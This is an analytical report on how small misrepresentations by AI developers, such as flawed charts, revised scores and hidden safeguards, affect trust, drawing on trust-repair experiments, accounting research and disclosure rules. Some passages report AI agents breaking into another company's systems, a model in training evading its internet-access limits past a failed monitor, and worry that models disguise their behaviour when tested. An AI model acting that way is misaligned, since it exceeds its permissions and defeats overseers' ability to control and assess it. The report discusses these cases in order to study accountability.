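When the students did not know the truth, the better response depended on the accusation. If the candidate was accused of ignorance, the integrity rating was about one point higher after an apology than after a denial. If the accusation was deliberate misreporting, the rating was 1.7 points lower after an apology. Both effects are large, at about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations.

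Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people judge ability and honesty. A single success is good evidence of ability, because an incompetent person could not have managed it, while a single failure can happen to anyone. One honest act is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people often tell the truth when it suits them, but people take a single fraud as strong evidence of dishonesty, because they assume an honest person would never commit one. People therefore lose a great deal of trust in someone who admits a fraud but little in someone who admits a blunder.

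An apology for a blunder did not fully repair the candidate's reputation. After she apologised, her integrity rating matched the pilot group's rating from before the accusation (5.32), but her competence rating was lower (4.56, compared with 5.64). Doubt about competence could matter as much to an AI developer as doubt about honesty, because readers who believe that a company is honest may still wonder whether it tests its models properly.

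Denying a mistake can damage trust more than apologising for it. A candidate who denied a mistake and was then found guilty got an integrity rating of 2.62, about the same as one who had misreported income on purpose. If she had apologised for the same mistake, her rating would have been about two points higher. OpenAI ran a similar risk when it gave three different explanations for withdrawing its GPT-6 Astra post. The real reason, whatever it was, may have been less damaging than appearing to cover it up.

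However, a candidate found guilty of deliberate misreporting was rated no lower on integrity after falsely denying it than after apologizing. Kim and colleagues worried that this gives guilty people a reason to deny everything. Students were much less willing to hire her after a false denial (2.82) than after an apology (4.07), but someone who expects the truth to stay hidden would still gain by denying.

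Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, ran a similar test with a company instead of a job candidate. They gave 282 students at Lund University in Sweden two invented newspaper articles about an energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. The evidence was either weak or included hidden-camera footage, and the company either apologised or denied the allegations.

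Fuoli and colleagues had predicted that an apology would work better when the evidence was strong, but it did not. With weak evidence, students rated the company's integrity 3.6 out of 7 after a denial and 2.4 after an apology. With strong evidence, the ratings were 3.2 and 2.4, and the students were about equally willing to rely on the company after either response.

This result calls for caution for three reasons. The students rated the strong evidence only 4.8 out of 7 for strength, so many may have thought the company could be innocent. They also gave their opinions straight after reading, before any investigation could have exposed a false denial. And Swedes have unusually high trust in other people and the courts, which may have made the students readier to believe the company.

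The two studies suggest that a developer protects its reputation best by apologising and calling the lapse a mistake, as Sam Altman did when he blamed tired staff for the GPT-5 charts. But a dishonest company would have reason to say this too. The details of those charts suggest that his explanation may be true, and such details are better evidence than how sincere the apology sounds.

### Lying and the recovery of trust

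Readers can watch an AI developer for years, but Kim's students judged a stranger only once. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed 262 people, mostly students, through seven rounds of a game. In each round, the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. Passing the money therefore measured trust, and it closely matched how much players said they trusted their partner.

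The partner was in fact following a script, keeping everything in the first two rounds and returning $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half of the players received notes promising them $12. Before the third round, players received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

Because the partner's behaviour was the same for everyone, any difference between the groups came from the messages. Among players who received no apology or later promise, trust largely recovered if the partner had never lied. But those he had lied to were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round, so four rounds of good behaviour had not undone the harm from the false promises. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated from the trend that a gap of 37 points would remain in the long run. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 17 points, and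 is projected from only a few rounds.

If the partner had not broken an earlier promise, his new one made players 58 percentage points more likely to pass the money in the third round. If he had broken one, the gain was 51 points smaller, so the new promise had almost no effect. Even for honest partners, the benefit faded as players saw for themselves that the money was coming back. The apology had no significant effect at any stage.

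This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that an apology could help. But the candidate in their study also promised that the mistake would not happen again, and that promise may explain most of the benefit. Schweitzer and colleagues tested the apology and the promise separately. They also point out that their apology was short and offered no explanation or compensation, so a better one might have worked.

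Lying was more profitable only at first. On average across all versions of the game, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who kept the money without having promised anything. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48. Three of these later rounds were enough to erase the liar's early lead of about $7.

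The game probably makes regaining trust look easier than it is for AI developers. After every round, players learned what their partner had returned, or would have returned if they had passed the money. Readers of a safety framework seldom learn whether the company followed it, so a developer that has misled them has few ways to prove that it has changed.

The result also gives companies a reason to promise little. The partner who took the money without saying anything regained most of the players' trust, but the one who had made a specific promise did not. Developers that make many safety commitments have more chances to fall short, and they may also lose more trust when they do.

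### When a correction helps

Readers of a correction learn that the company made a mistake and that it checks its own work. Those who already knew about the mistake learn only that it checks its work, so the correction should improve their opinion of the company. Those who had not noticed the mistake learn both, and their trust may fall.

Research on robots and chatbots shows that correcting errors can improve people's opinion of the machine. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people thought machines that corrected their own errors were more capable than machines that made none. It also cites work on repeated failures, in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises never fully restored trust, but showing that the machine had improved raised trust above its original level. This fits the money game, where good behaviour did more for trust in the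 long run than any message.

In journalism, however, openness can reduce trust. Earlier studies found that readers may trust an article less after learning that a news organisation used AI to write it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested this with 40 people who read political and lifestyle stories with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only some notices lowered trust, and about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed kind. The study is small, and disclosing the use of AI differs from admitting an error. But a news organisation that publishes a correction faces much the same problem, because it draws attention to something unflattering that many readers would have missed.

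The contrast may arise because people who watch a machine correct its own error see it demonstrate a useful skill, while readers of a correction note learn of a weakness and can't see whether anyone has fixed the cause. The corrected article is also compared with one that readers believe has no errors, so disclosing the error appears to damage credibility even if it leaves readers better informed.

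Anthropic's replacement of its Claude Sonnet 5 chart is more like the note than the machine. Keeping the old chart beside the new one, as Vincent Schmalbach wanted, would have let readers see the improvement. Developers could also report what they changed in their checking process, which would come closer than an apology to demonstrating an improvement.

It also matters who makes the correction. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people watched a professional adviser who sometimes made errors, while an AI assistant either stayed silent, stepped in unprompted or responded when needed. The errors lowered trust in the adviser, and the way the assistant stepped in made no significant difference to the drop. Someone else's correction may protect the client without protecting the adviser's reputation. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely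 on outsiders to find its mistakes, even if it fixes them quickly.

### How investors react to errors in company accounts

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must correct past accounts that turn out to be wrong, so accounting researchers can study thousands of errors with real money at stake. If an error was material, meaning large or important enough to matter to investors, the company must publish a restatement and warn investors in a separate public filing. If the error was immaterial to the earlier accounts, the company can revise the figures in its next report without that warning, which accountants call a "little r" restatement.

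In *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (2008), Hennes, Leone and Miller separated restatements that corrected honest errors from those that corrected irregularities, which are deliberate misstatements. Share prices fell by an average of 2% when companies corrected errors and 14% when they corrected irregularities. Hennes and colleagues checked their classification against lawsuits. Most of the irregularities led to class actions alleging fraud, but only one of the errors did.

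Lost trust accounts for only part of the 12-point difference. Deliberate misstatements may also involve more money, and investors expect lawsuits and fines to follow. *Accounting Restatements*, a study of cases from 1986 to 2001, lists several reasons why investors treat a restatement as bad news, including that faulty accounts may reflect wider problems in how managers run the company. A similar worry about AI developers is that a careless chart may reflect careless testing.

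Another study isolates the loss of credibility better because it looks at how investors respond to the company's later earnings reports. A company's share price normally rises when it reports higher profits than expected, and a larger rise for the same surprise means that investors put more faith in the figures. Suppose an extra $1 of profit per share normally adds $5 to the share price. If it adds only $3 after a restatement, investors are discounting the company's new figures. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reports that this response stayed weaker for 11 quarters, or nearly three years, after restatements that involved irregularities and not just honest errors.

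The share-price studies and the experiments both found that people react much more strongly to apparent dishonesty than to error. In the tax experiment, the false return was the same in both versions and only the apparent intention differed. In the money game, every player's partner kept the same amount, and only the earlier promise differed. The agreement is useful because the methods have different weaknesses. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, while investors have a lot at stake but may be reacting to several things at once.

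Readers of an AI developer's corrections often can't tell whether an error was honest or deliberate. The share-price figures give a rough idea of how much that uncertainty could matter. If investors saw a 10% chance that a restatement corrected a deliberate error, and simply weighted the average falls of 2% for honest errors and 14% for deliberate ones, the price would fall by 3.2% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14). That is more than half again as large as the fall for an error known to be honest. On this reasoning, a developer gains more by giving readers evidence of how an error happened than by arguing that it was small.

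### Whether small accounting errors predict large ones

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, come closest to testing whether small lapses are a good reason for distrust. They studied a large sample of corrections that companies classed as immaterial. According to the University of Arizona (2021), where Choudhary works, companies that made such corrections were more likely to report further errors, both immaterial and material, to disclose serious weaknesses in their internal controls, and to receive letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission questioning their reports. Choudhary said that small errors were "an equal or better indicator" of potential problems than material errors corrected through restatements.

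This finding supports taking small errors seriously, because it suggests that unreliable companies make more of them, as the Bayesian argument requires. It also suggests that the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it reveals about a company's reliability. A company with weak controls will make errors of every size, and whether a particular one is large may be mostly luck.

Another possible explanation for part of the link is that some of the errors reported as small were material. Companies decide whether an error is material, subject to their auditors' review, and they have good reason to call it immaterial because that avoids a public warning. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019) raises this possibility, noting that formal restatements had declined dramatically while quiet revisions had become more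 common. The accounting firm Grant Thornton reports that the regulator's staff found a similar trend between 2013 and 2020, when the total number of restatements fell but the share of "little r" corrections rose to about 76%. The staff also thought that some companies' reasoning was biased towards calling errors immaterial.

AI developers make similar decisions about labels, but no auditor questions them. Anthropic, for example, called its higher threshold for biological weapons a clarification, and readers who assumed that clarifications were unimportant would have skipped it. If companies choose the mildest available label, they will describe some of their most informative changes as minor.

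### Applying the accounting evidence to unaudited companies

The accounting result depends on the same finance department usually producing both the small and large figures in a company's accounts, under the same controls, so that an error in either is evidence about both. At AI developers, mostly different people produce launch charts and safety tests, so the accounting evidence applies best to errors within one kind of work, such as a series of system cards.

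Auditors examine a company's accounts every year, and the company must correct any significant mistakes they find, so a lack of corrections is some evidence that the accounts are sound. But an AI developer that reports no corrections may have made no mistakes, or it may not have looked for them, as was true of OpenAI before it checked whether graders had seen its models' reasoning.

Investors can also often learn whether a misstatement was deliberate, because regulators, courts and outside investigators look into the worst cases. Nobody routinely investigates a favourable benchmark score, so outsiders have to infer a developer's motive from the pattern of errors or from what former staff say. Neither gives them a finding that would justify a reaction as strong as the 14% fall in share price associated with accounting fraud.

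Someone could repeat Choudhary's study with AI developers by counting each company's small errors and seeing which companies later had serious safety failures. The main obstacle is the small number of companies. Suppose there were 12 developers, six with many small errors and six with few, and that serious failures occurred at four of the first group and one of the second. Small errors would seem to quadruple the risk, but chance alone would put at least four of the five failures in the first group about one time in eight.

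## Surveys and public reactions: whether trust has changed

People can lose trust in an AI developer because they stop believing what it tells them, or because they believe it but doubt that it can keep its models under control. Small misrepresentations mainly threaten the first kind of trust. The scientists, campaigners and departing employees who turned against OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 mostly described losing confidence in the companies' ability to control their models. Some insiders had objected to misleading statements, but those statements concerned a company's history or contracts, not a chart or a benchmark score.

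### Why polls cannot isolate the effect

A poll measures the first kind of trust only if it asks about it directly, for example whether people believe what AI companies publish about their safety tests, or whether they trust the companies to regulate themselves. Questions about whether AI is frightening or moving too fast measure something else, because an honest company can frighten people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. These statements give readers more reason to fear AI, but if anything they also suggest that Anthropic's staff speak frankly.

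Even a well-worded poll would usually miss the effect of a misdrawn chart, because few people hear about one. Suppose 5% of adults heard about the GPT-5 charts, and the share of them who trusted OpenAI fell by 10 percentage points. Trust among all adults would then fall by half a point. The table shows how many people a pollster would have to survey both before and after an episode to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The shares and falls are invented, and the calculation assumes that the samples are random and that about half of adults trusted the company at first.

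| Adults who hear of the episode | Fall in trust among them | Fall among all adults | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | about 157,000 |
| 20% | 10 points | 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 20% | 20 points | 4 points | about 2,450 |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | about 1,570 |

National polls often question only a thousand or two thousand people, so they could reliably detect only the largest of these falls.

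Even a large poll would struggle to isolate the effect of a small misrepresentation from that of other events around the same time. OpenAI showed the faulty charts while launching GPT-5, so a poll taken the following week would also have reflected opinions of the model. Even more happened in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, the dismissal of three of its safety researchers, and a hastily written safety pledge that AI executives signed in the week they met President Trump. If trust fell then, any of these could have been the cause, as could worry about jobs. Public trust in AI companies may have risen or fallen, but a change in either direction would be poor evidence about the effect of small misrepresentations.

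Expert graders follow the companies closely, so they are more likely to know about small misrepresentations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose even though its departing chief scientist had admitted in January that the company had "fudged" Llama 4's results a little. The graders evidently did not treat the admission as decisive, though Meta's rank also depended on how the other companies did. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers, so a company could gain more from better testing than it lost from a flattering score. Mistral objected that the method penalised companies that let customers download and modify their models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat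 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Critics who publicly explain why they distrust a company provide more direct evidence of what causes distrust, but they are few, unrepresentative and not always candid about their motives.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control. They wrote that it courted investors, employees and the public with "safety branding" but had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

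Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center's announcement accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping in February its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Neither these charges nor the statement mentions a chart, a benchmark score or a system card.

The signers were unusually varied. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some signers, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, run AI businesses and may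 have a commercial interest in the outcome, but no single interest explains a list this broad.

Several signers had taken part in the smaller disputes. Gary Marcus had criticised OpenAI's presentation of o3, and Igor Babuschkin had defended xAI's Grok 3 chart. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, which brought the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI. They knew that developers' published statements could be wrong or misleading, but the text they signed focused on racing, pledges and power.

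A short statement has to leave most things out, and companies other than Anthropic made the best-known chart errors. But Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard was also embarrassing, and it had angered both safety researchers and people who wanted open access to AI, so it would have suited this coalition well. Its absence from the statement suggests that the organisers thought other complaints were more serious, or at least more persuasive.

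The word "quietly" comes closest to a complaint about disclosure, and it is only partly fair. If the signers meant the promise to pause, which was the Center's own example, the word leaves a false impression, because Anthropic announced that it was dropping that promise and gave its reasons. But Zhu found that readers could not have identified most of the significant changes in the same revision from Anthropic's account.

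Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is also its best defence against the charge that it is racing. Some critics had never trusted the company much, so neither the new policy nor a faulty chart could have lowered their trust very far. One of them, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that with the policy change Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety".

### Two resignations

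Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" in a post quoted by Harici, a Turkish news site. He accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), he also said the companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

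Coxon's quoted complaints do not mention misleading publications. His argument partly relied on the companies' sincerity, since he thought the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about this, though he also believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Their exchange could make a reader less confident that Anthropic can control AI, but it gives no reason to think the company lies.

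David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is a better test, because publishing safety information was his job. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on the safety team. He had also helped draft the company's safety framework. He oversaw launch reports, so he was better placed than most to know if they had misled readers.

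Published accounts of his essay in The Atlantic mention no such complaint. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's haste and its practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared. He thought this practice guaranteed failures that would grow as the models became more capable. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

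His examples were failures of control. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes another case, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff.

Robinson came closest to the subject of disclosure when he called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". 爱范儿 adds that he worried models might recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. If he is right, a developer could report every result accurately and still give readers a false picture of the model, because the test was poor.

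His apparent silence about misleading reports is only weak evidence that they were accurate, because he would have been criticising his own work and may have had to keep some matters confidential. But he did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that they were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. That same week it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests, which supports the reply.

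Readers also questioned the critics' motives. 爱范儿 reports that most of the prominent comments Robinson's essay drew on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were sceptical of him, and that some people wanted departing employees to disclose how much company stock they held or had sold. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. Coxon had already told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

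### Insiders who objected to published statements

In March 2025 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history in a post about its approach to safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If OpenAI inaccurately described its earlier caution as unnecessary, it could use that account to justify being less cautious later.

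A dispute at Anthropic involved a more direct charge of dishonesty. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post about agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. The post called a co-founder's public statement that the agreements had been ambiguous "a straightforward lie", citing former employees who said the terms were explicit. The allegation may be wrong, since an ambiguous contract can look explicit to the person it restrains. But if it is true, the statement was not an accidental error, because the co-founder was defending the company against people who had seen the documents.

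OpenAI said that it had dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive material. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, complained that the company had disclosed too little about that material. According to 爱范儿, he accepted that researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information mattered. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had protected a trade secret or punished people for raising an alarm.

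The most serious of these complaints concerned a broken promise that outsiders could not have checked. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% or 2%, at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. A shortfall that large in resources for safety work is too serious to count as a small misrepresentation, and it is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's safety commitments than the height of a bar in a chart.

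### Investors and customers

Investors showed little sign of alarm. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe it as the largest share offering ever.

The sale is a poor test of the statement published the day before, because companies normally set the offer price before trading starts, after weeks of gathering orders. But investors had months to learn about the hidden Fable 5 safeguard and Anthropic's changing explanation of its cyber incidents. These episodes did not stop them from buying, though they could have lowered the price. A fall of 2%, the average after companies corrected honest accounting errors, would have been $30 billion here, but nobody could detect a discount of that size in a single sale without knowing what the shares would otherwise have sold for.

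Investors also did not need to trust Anthropic's safety claims to buy the shares. The Center for AI Safety complained that Anthropic was promoting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, so some may have bought shares because of the same work that alarmed critics.

User numbers and sales would be hard to interpret for a similar reason. A programmer may disbelieve a launch post and keep paying for the model because it writes good code. If either measure grew after a criticised launch, that would show that any loss of trust had not outweighed the product's usefulness, but customers might still have stopped believing the company about dangers they could not check.

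### An experiment that could isolate the effect

A survey experiment could separate the effect of a small misrepresentation from everything else in the news. Researchers could ask 8,000 adults to read an article about an invented developer's new model, ending with the company's statement that the model had passed its safety tests. Each person would read one of five versions, assigned at random:

- The article reports no problem.
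- The company finds and corrects a misdrawn chart.
- An outsider finds the same chart error.
- The company withdraws a promise to pause.
- One of the company's models breaks into another firm's systems.

Participants would then estimate the chance that the safety statement was true, and separately rate the company's honesty, its competence and their own fear of AI. Only the reported problem would differ between the groups, so the researchers could attribute any difference in answers beyond chance to that problem. With 1,600 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share who trusted the company. They could also let participants bet a small sum on whether an independent test would confirm the safety statement, since people may express more outrage in a survey than they would act on.

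An invented company has no reputation, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with real companies. People who already distrust OpenAI may take a chart error as confirmation, while its admirers may excuse it. A separate sample of government officials and corporate buyers would also be useful, because they are more likely than most people to read system cards and act on them. Questioning participants again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

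Everyone in the two chart-error groups would read about the error, but most of the public never hears of one. To estimate the effect on national opinion, the researchers would therefore have to multiply their result by the share of people who had heard about a real episode. An ordinary poll could measure that share.

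## Reporting rules and laws, tested against the episodes

Researchers have written reporting rules that would stop many of these lapses, and California has had a law against some of the lapses since January 2026. The researchers' rules mostly cover test results, so they would have helped most with launch charts. Misleading charts still fall under ordinary consumer protection law because the new AI laws mostly address catastrophic risk.

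### What the proposed standards require

The most detailed proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues revised the criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Reed and colleagues used this checklist to grade reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

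Several of the criteria address faults that also appear in launch posts. A developer must say which version of the model it tested and whether it released that version. To get full marks, a developer that released a different version must estimate how much the two differ in ability. It must describe its prompts, tools, harness and computing limits, give a measure of uncertainty, and say how many times it ran the test. It must also report results under other important conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, or say that it tried none. McCaslin and colleagues hope this last requirement will discourage cherry-picking.

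Another criterion, which is harder to meet, requires the developer to say what evidence would have changed its safety conclusion and whether it committed to this before testing, either publicly or with a credible outsider. In a worked example, a fictional developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, one of which is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Mowshowitz could find nothing like this for the biology threshold in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2.

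*Evaluation Cards* uses software instead of a form to collect published results and record exactly what each one measured. For example, the software records a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH as accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It then flags missing settings, gaps in the documentation, who reported the score, and differences in method between scores that readers might compare. No field is compulsory, because earlier checklists duplicated work and few people adopted them. But the software can't flag a test that the developer never mentioned.

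The paper itself reports 10 interviews and 101,843 results in its abstract but 12 and 101,955 in its introduction. Nobody would suspect a motive for these small discrepancies, but they are a good reason to take published numbers directly from the data.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the evaluators. It recommends that reports state who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Reports should also give readers a way to request corrections. In 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025, the choice and payment of evaluators was the worst-documented item, averaging 0.15 out of 2.

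Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI made a simpler proposal after OpenAI changed its GPT-6 Astra scores. He told Forlini that when a company revises a score, the industry norm should be to report what has changed about the test. This would be practical at OpenAI because separate research teams calculate the scores but send them to a central team for publication, and that team could keep a record of the changes.

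These proposals and the complaints of the developers' critics suggest nine rules.

| Rule | Closest existing proposal or practice |
|---|---|
| Print the full test settings beside every score | *Evaluation Cards*, STREAM |
| Test the released version, or state the difference beside the score | STREAM |
| Use the same settings for rivals | ARC Prize's standard harness |
| Give error bars and the number of runs | STREAM, Miller's guide |
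| List tests run but not reported | STREAM, in part |
| Have software draw charts from published data | Schmalbach's request for the data behind Anthropic's charts |
| Keep a dated changelog that preserves old values | Chen's proposal, Anthropic's changelogs |
| State in advance what result would change a safety conclusion | STREAM |
| Have outsiders verify important claims | STREAM for secret details, Audit Cards for the outsiders' own disclosures |

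### Which episodes the rules would have changed

In the next table, a rule counts as preventing an episode if following it would have left readers with no false impression, and as exposing one if readers could have found the problem from what the rule made public. Rules not listed in a row would have made little difference to that episode.

| Episode | Rule that would have prevented it | Rule that would have exposed it |
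|---|---|---|
| Google's staged Gemini video | Full settings | |
| o3's 25% on FrontierMath | None | Released version or stated difference; full settings; outside verification |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | None | None |
| Grok 3's 64-answer scores | Same settings for rivals | Full settings |
| Llama 4's LMArena rating | Released version or stated difference | List of unreported tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card, GPT-4.1's missing one | None | None |
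| GPT-5's misdrawn charts | Charts drawn from data | |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | Outside verification | |
| Anthropic's wrong attack speed | None | Changelog, as happened |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's missing safeguards | None | Result stated in advance |
| Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause | None | None |
| Graders seeing Claude's reasoning | None | Outside verification; changelog |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Released version or stated difference | |
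| Anthropic's first account of its cyber incidents | None | Outside verification |
| Astra's changing scores | None | Changelog; error bars and runs |
| Astra's mixed ARC-AGI-3 row | Same settings for rivals | Full settings |
| OpenAI's three explanations for withdrawing the Astra post | None | None |

By this count, the rules would have prevented seven of the 17 episodes, exposed another six and had no effect on the other four. But some of the rules were responses to these episodes, so the good fit is partly hindsight. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, cite both Chan's essay and the LMArena study. The eight episodes from 2026 are a fairer test, because most of the rules predate them. The rules would have prevented only two of those eight and exposed another four, whereas they would have prevented five of the nine earlier episodes.

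Some rules work only if developers apply them strictly. Meta disclosed that it had entered a special version of Llama 4 on LMArena, but not prominently. Such a difference has to appear beside the score. Similarly, Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in its system card, but a sentence beside the benchmark scores in the launch post would have told far more people that some requests got weaker answers than the tests implied.

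The four unaddressed episodes have little to do with how a company reports a score. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath is a conflict of interest, which an audit card would have revealed. The remedy for the two missing cards is a deadline for publishing them. No reporting rule can make a company keep a promise to pause or give one consistent reason for taking down a web page.

### A changelog entry for Astra's hallucination rate

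Most of these rules are easy to apply. OpenAI's revisions to one Astra score show what a proper changelog would contain. The times come from the archived copies Forlini compared and from the time of her article. The blanks mark details OpenAI has not disclosed.

| Hallucination rate, internal OpenAI test (lower is better) | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Time (US Eastern) | 3 September 2026, between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m. | By 8:12 p.m. on 4 September 2026 |
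| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% → 2% | 2% → 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% → 9.4% | 9.4% → 12.2% |
| Checkpoints tested | ____ | ____ |
| Harness and reasoning effort | ____ | ____ |
| Grader | ____ | ____ |
| Number of questions | ____ | ____ |
| Number of runs | ____ | ____ |
| Reason for the change | ____ | ____ |

Despite its blanks, the entry shows that both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their old values. Fresh runs of a noisy test would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so OpenAI probably replaced one set of results with another and then restored the first. The replacement also made Astra's advantage look larger, because Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

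OpenAI's general explanation that its fixes reflected its best estimates can justify both changes to this score only if those estimates changed twice in about a day. If the company had been required to fill in a line giving the reason for each change, it would have had to say which result was better and why.

### California's law on misleading safety statements

The main American law on AI safety disclosures did not require OpenAI to publish such a changelog. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from making such a statement about whether they are following their own safety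 framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A false claim that a model falls below a biological danger threshold could therefore break the law. Grok 3's mathematics scores, Llama 4's popularity rating and the GPT-5 coding chart do not concern catastrophic risk.

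SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were also reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone is not enough. If tired staff published a wrong result from a weapons-related test that they believed was correct, a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to publish the result without checking it.

The good-faith exception covers statements but not conduct, which matters in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model's High classification had activated the associated safeguards. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework, the exception would cover that statement. But the law separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no good-faith exception, so OpenAI would have to show that it had read the framework correctly.

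SB 53 also sets the deadline that Google lacked in 2025. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. Google would therefore find it hard today to defend a three-week delay by calling a widely available model a preview, if the model was above the computing threshold. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would also depend on that threshold rather than on OpenAI's own idea of the frontier.

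Developers keep more discretion over updates. They must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but they describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. The February 2026 dispute over Google's update to Deep Think was about this kind of judgement.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to list every change, so even a long justification, such as Anthropic's for dropping its promise to pause, can leave readers unaware of other changes. Readers would learn more about these changes from a dated changelog than from the disclosures the law requires.

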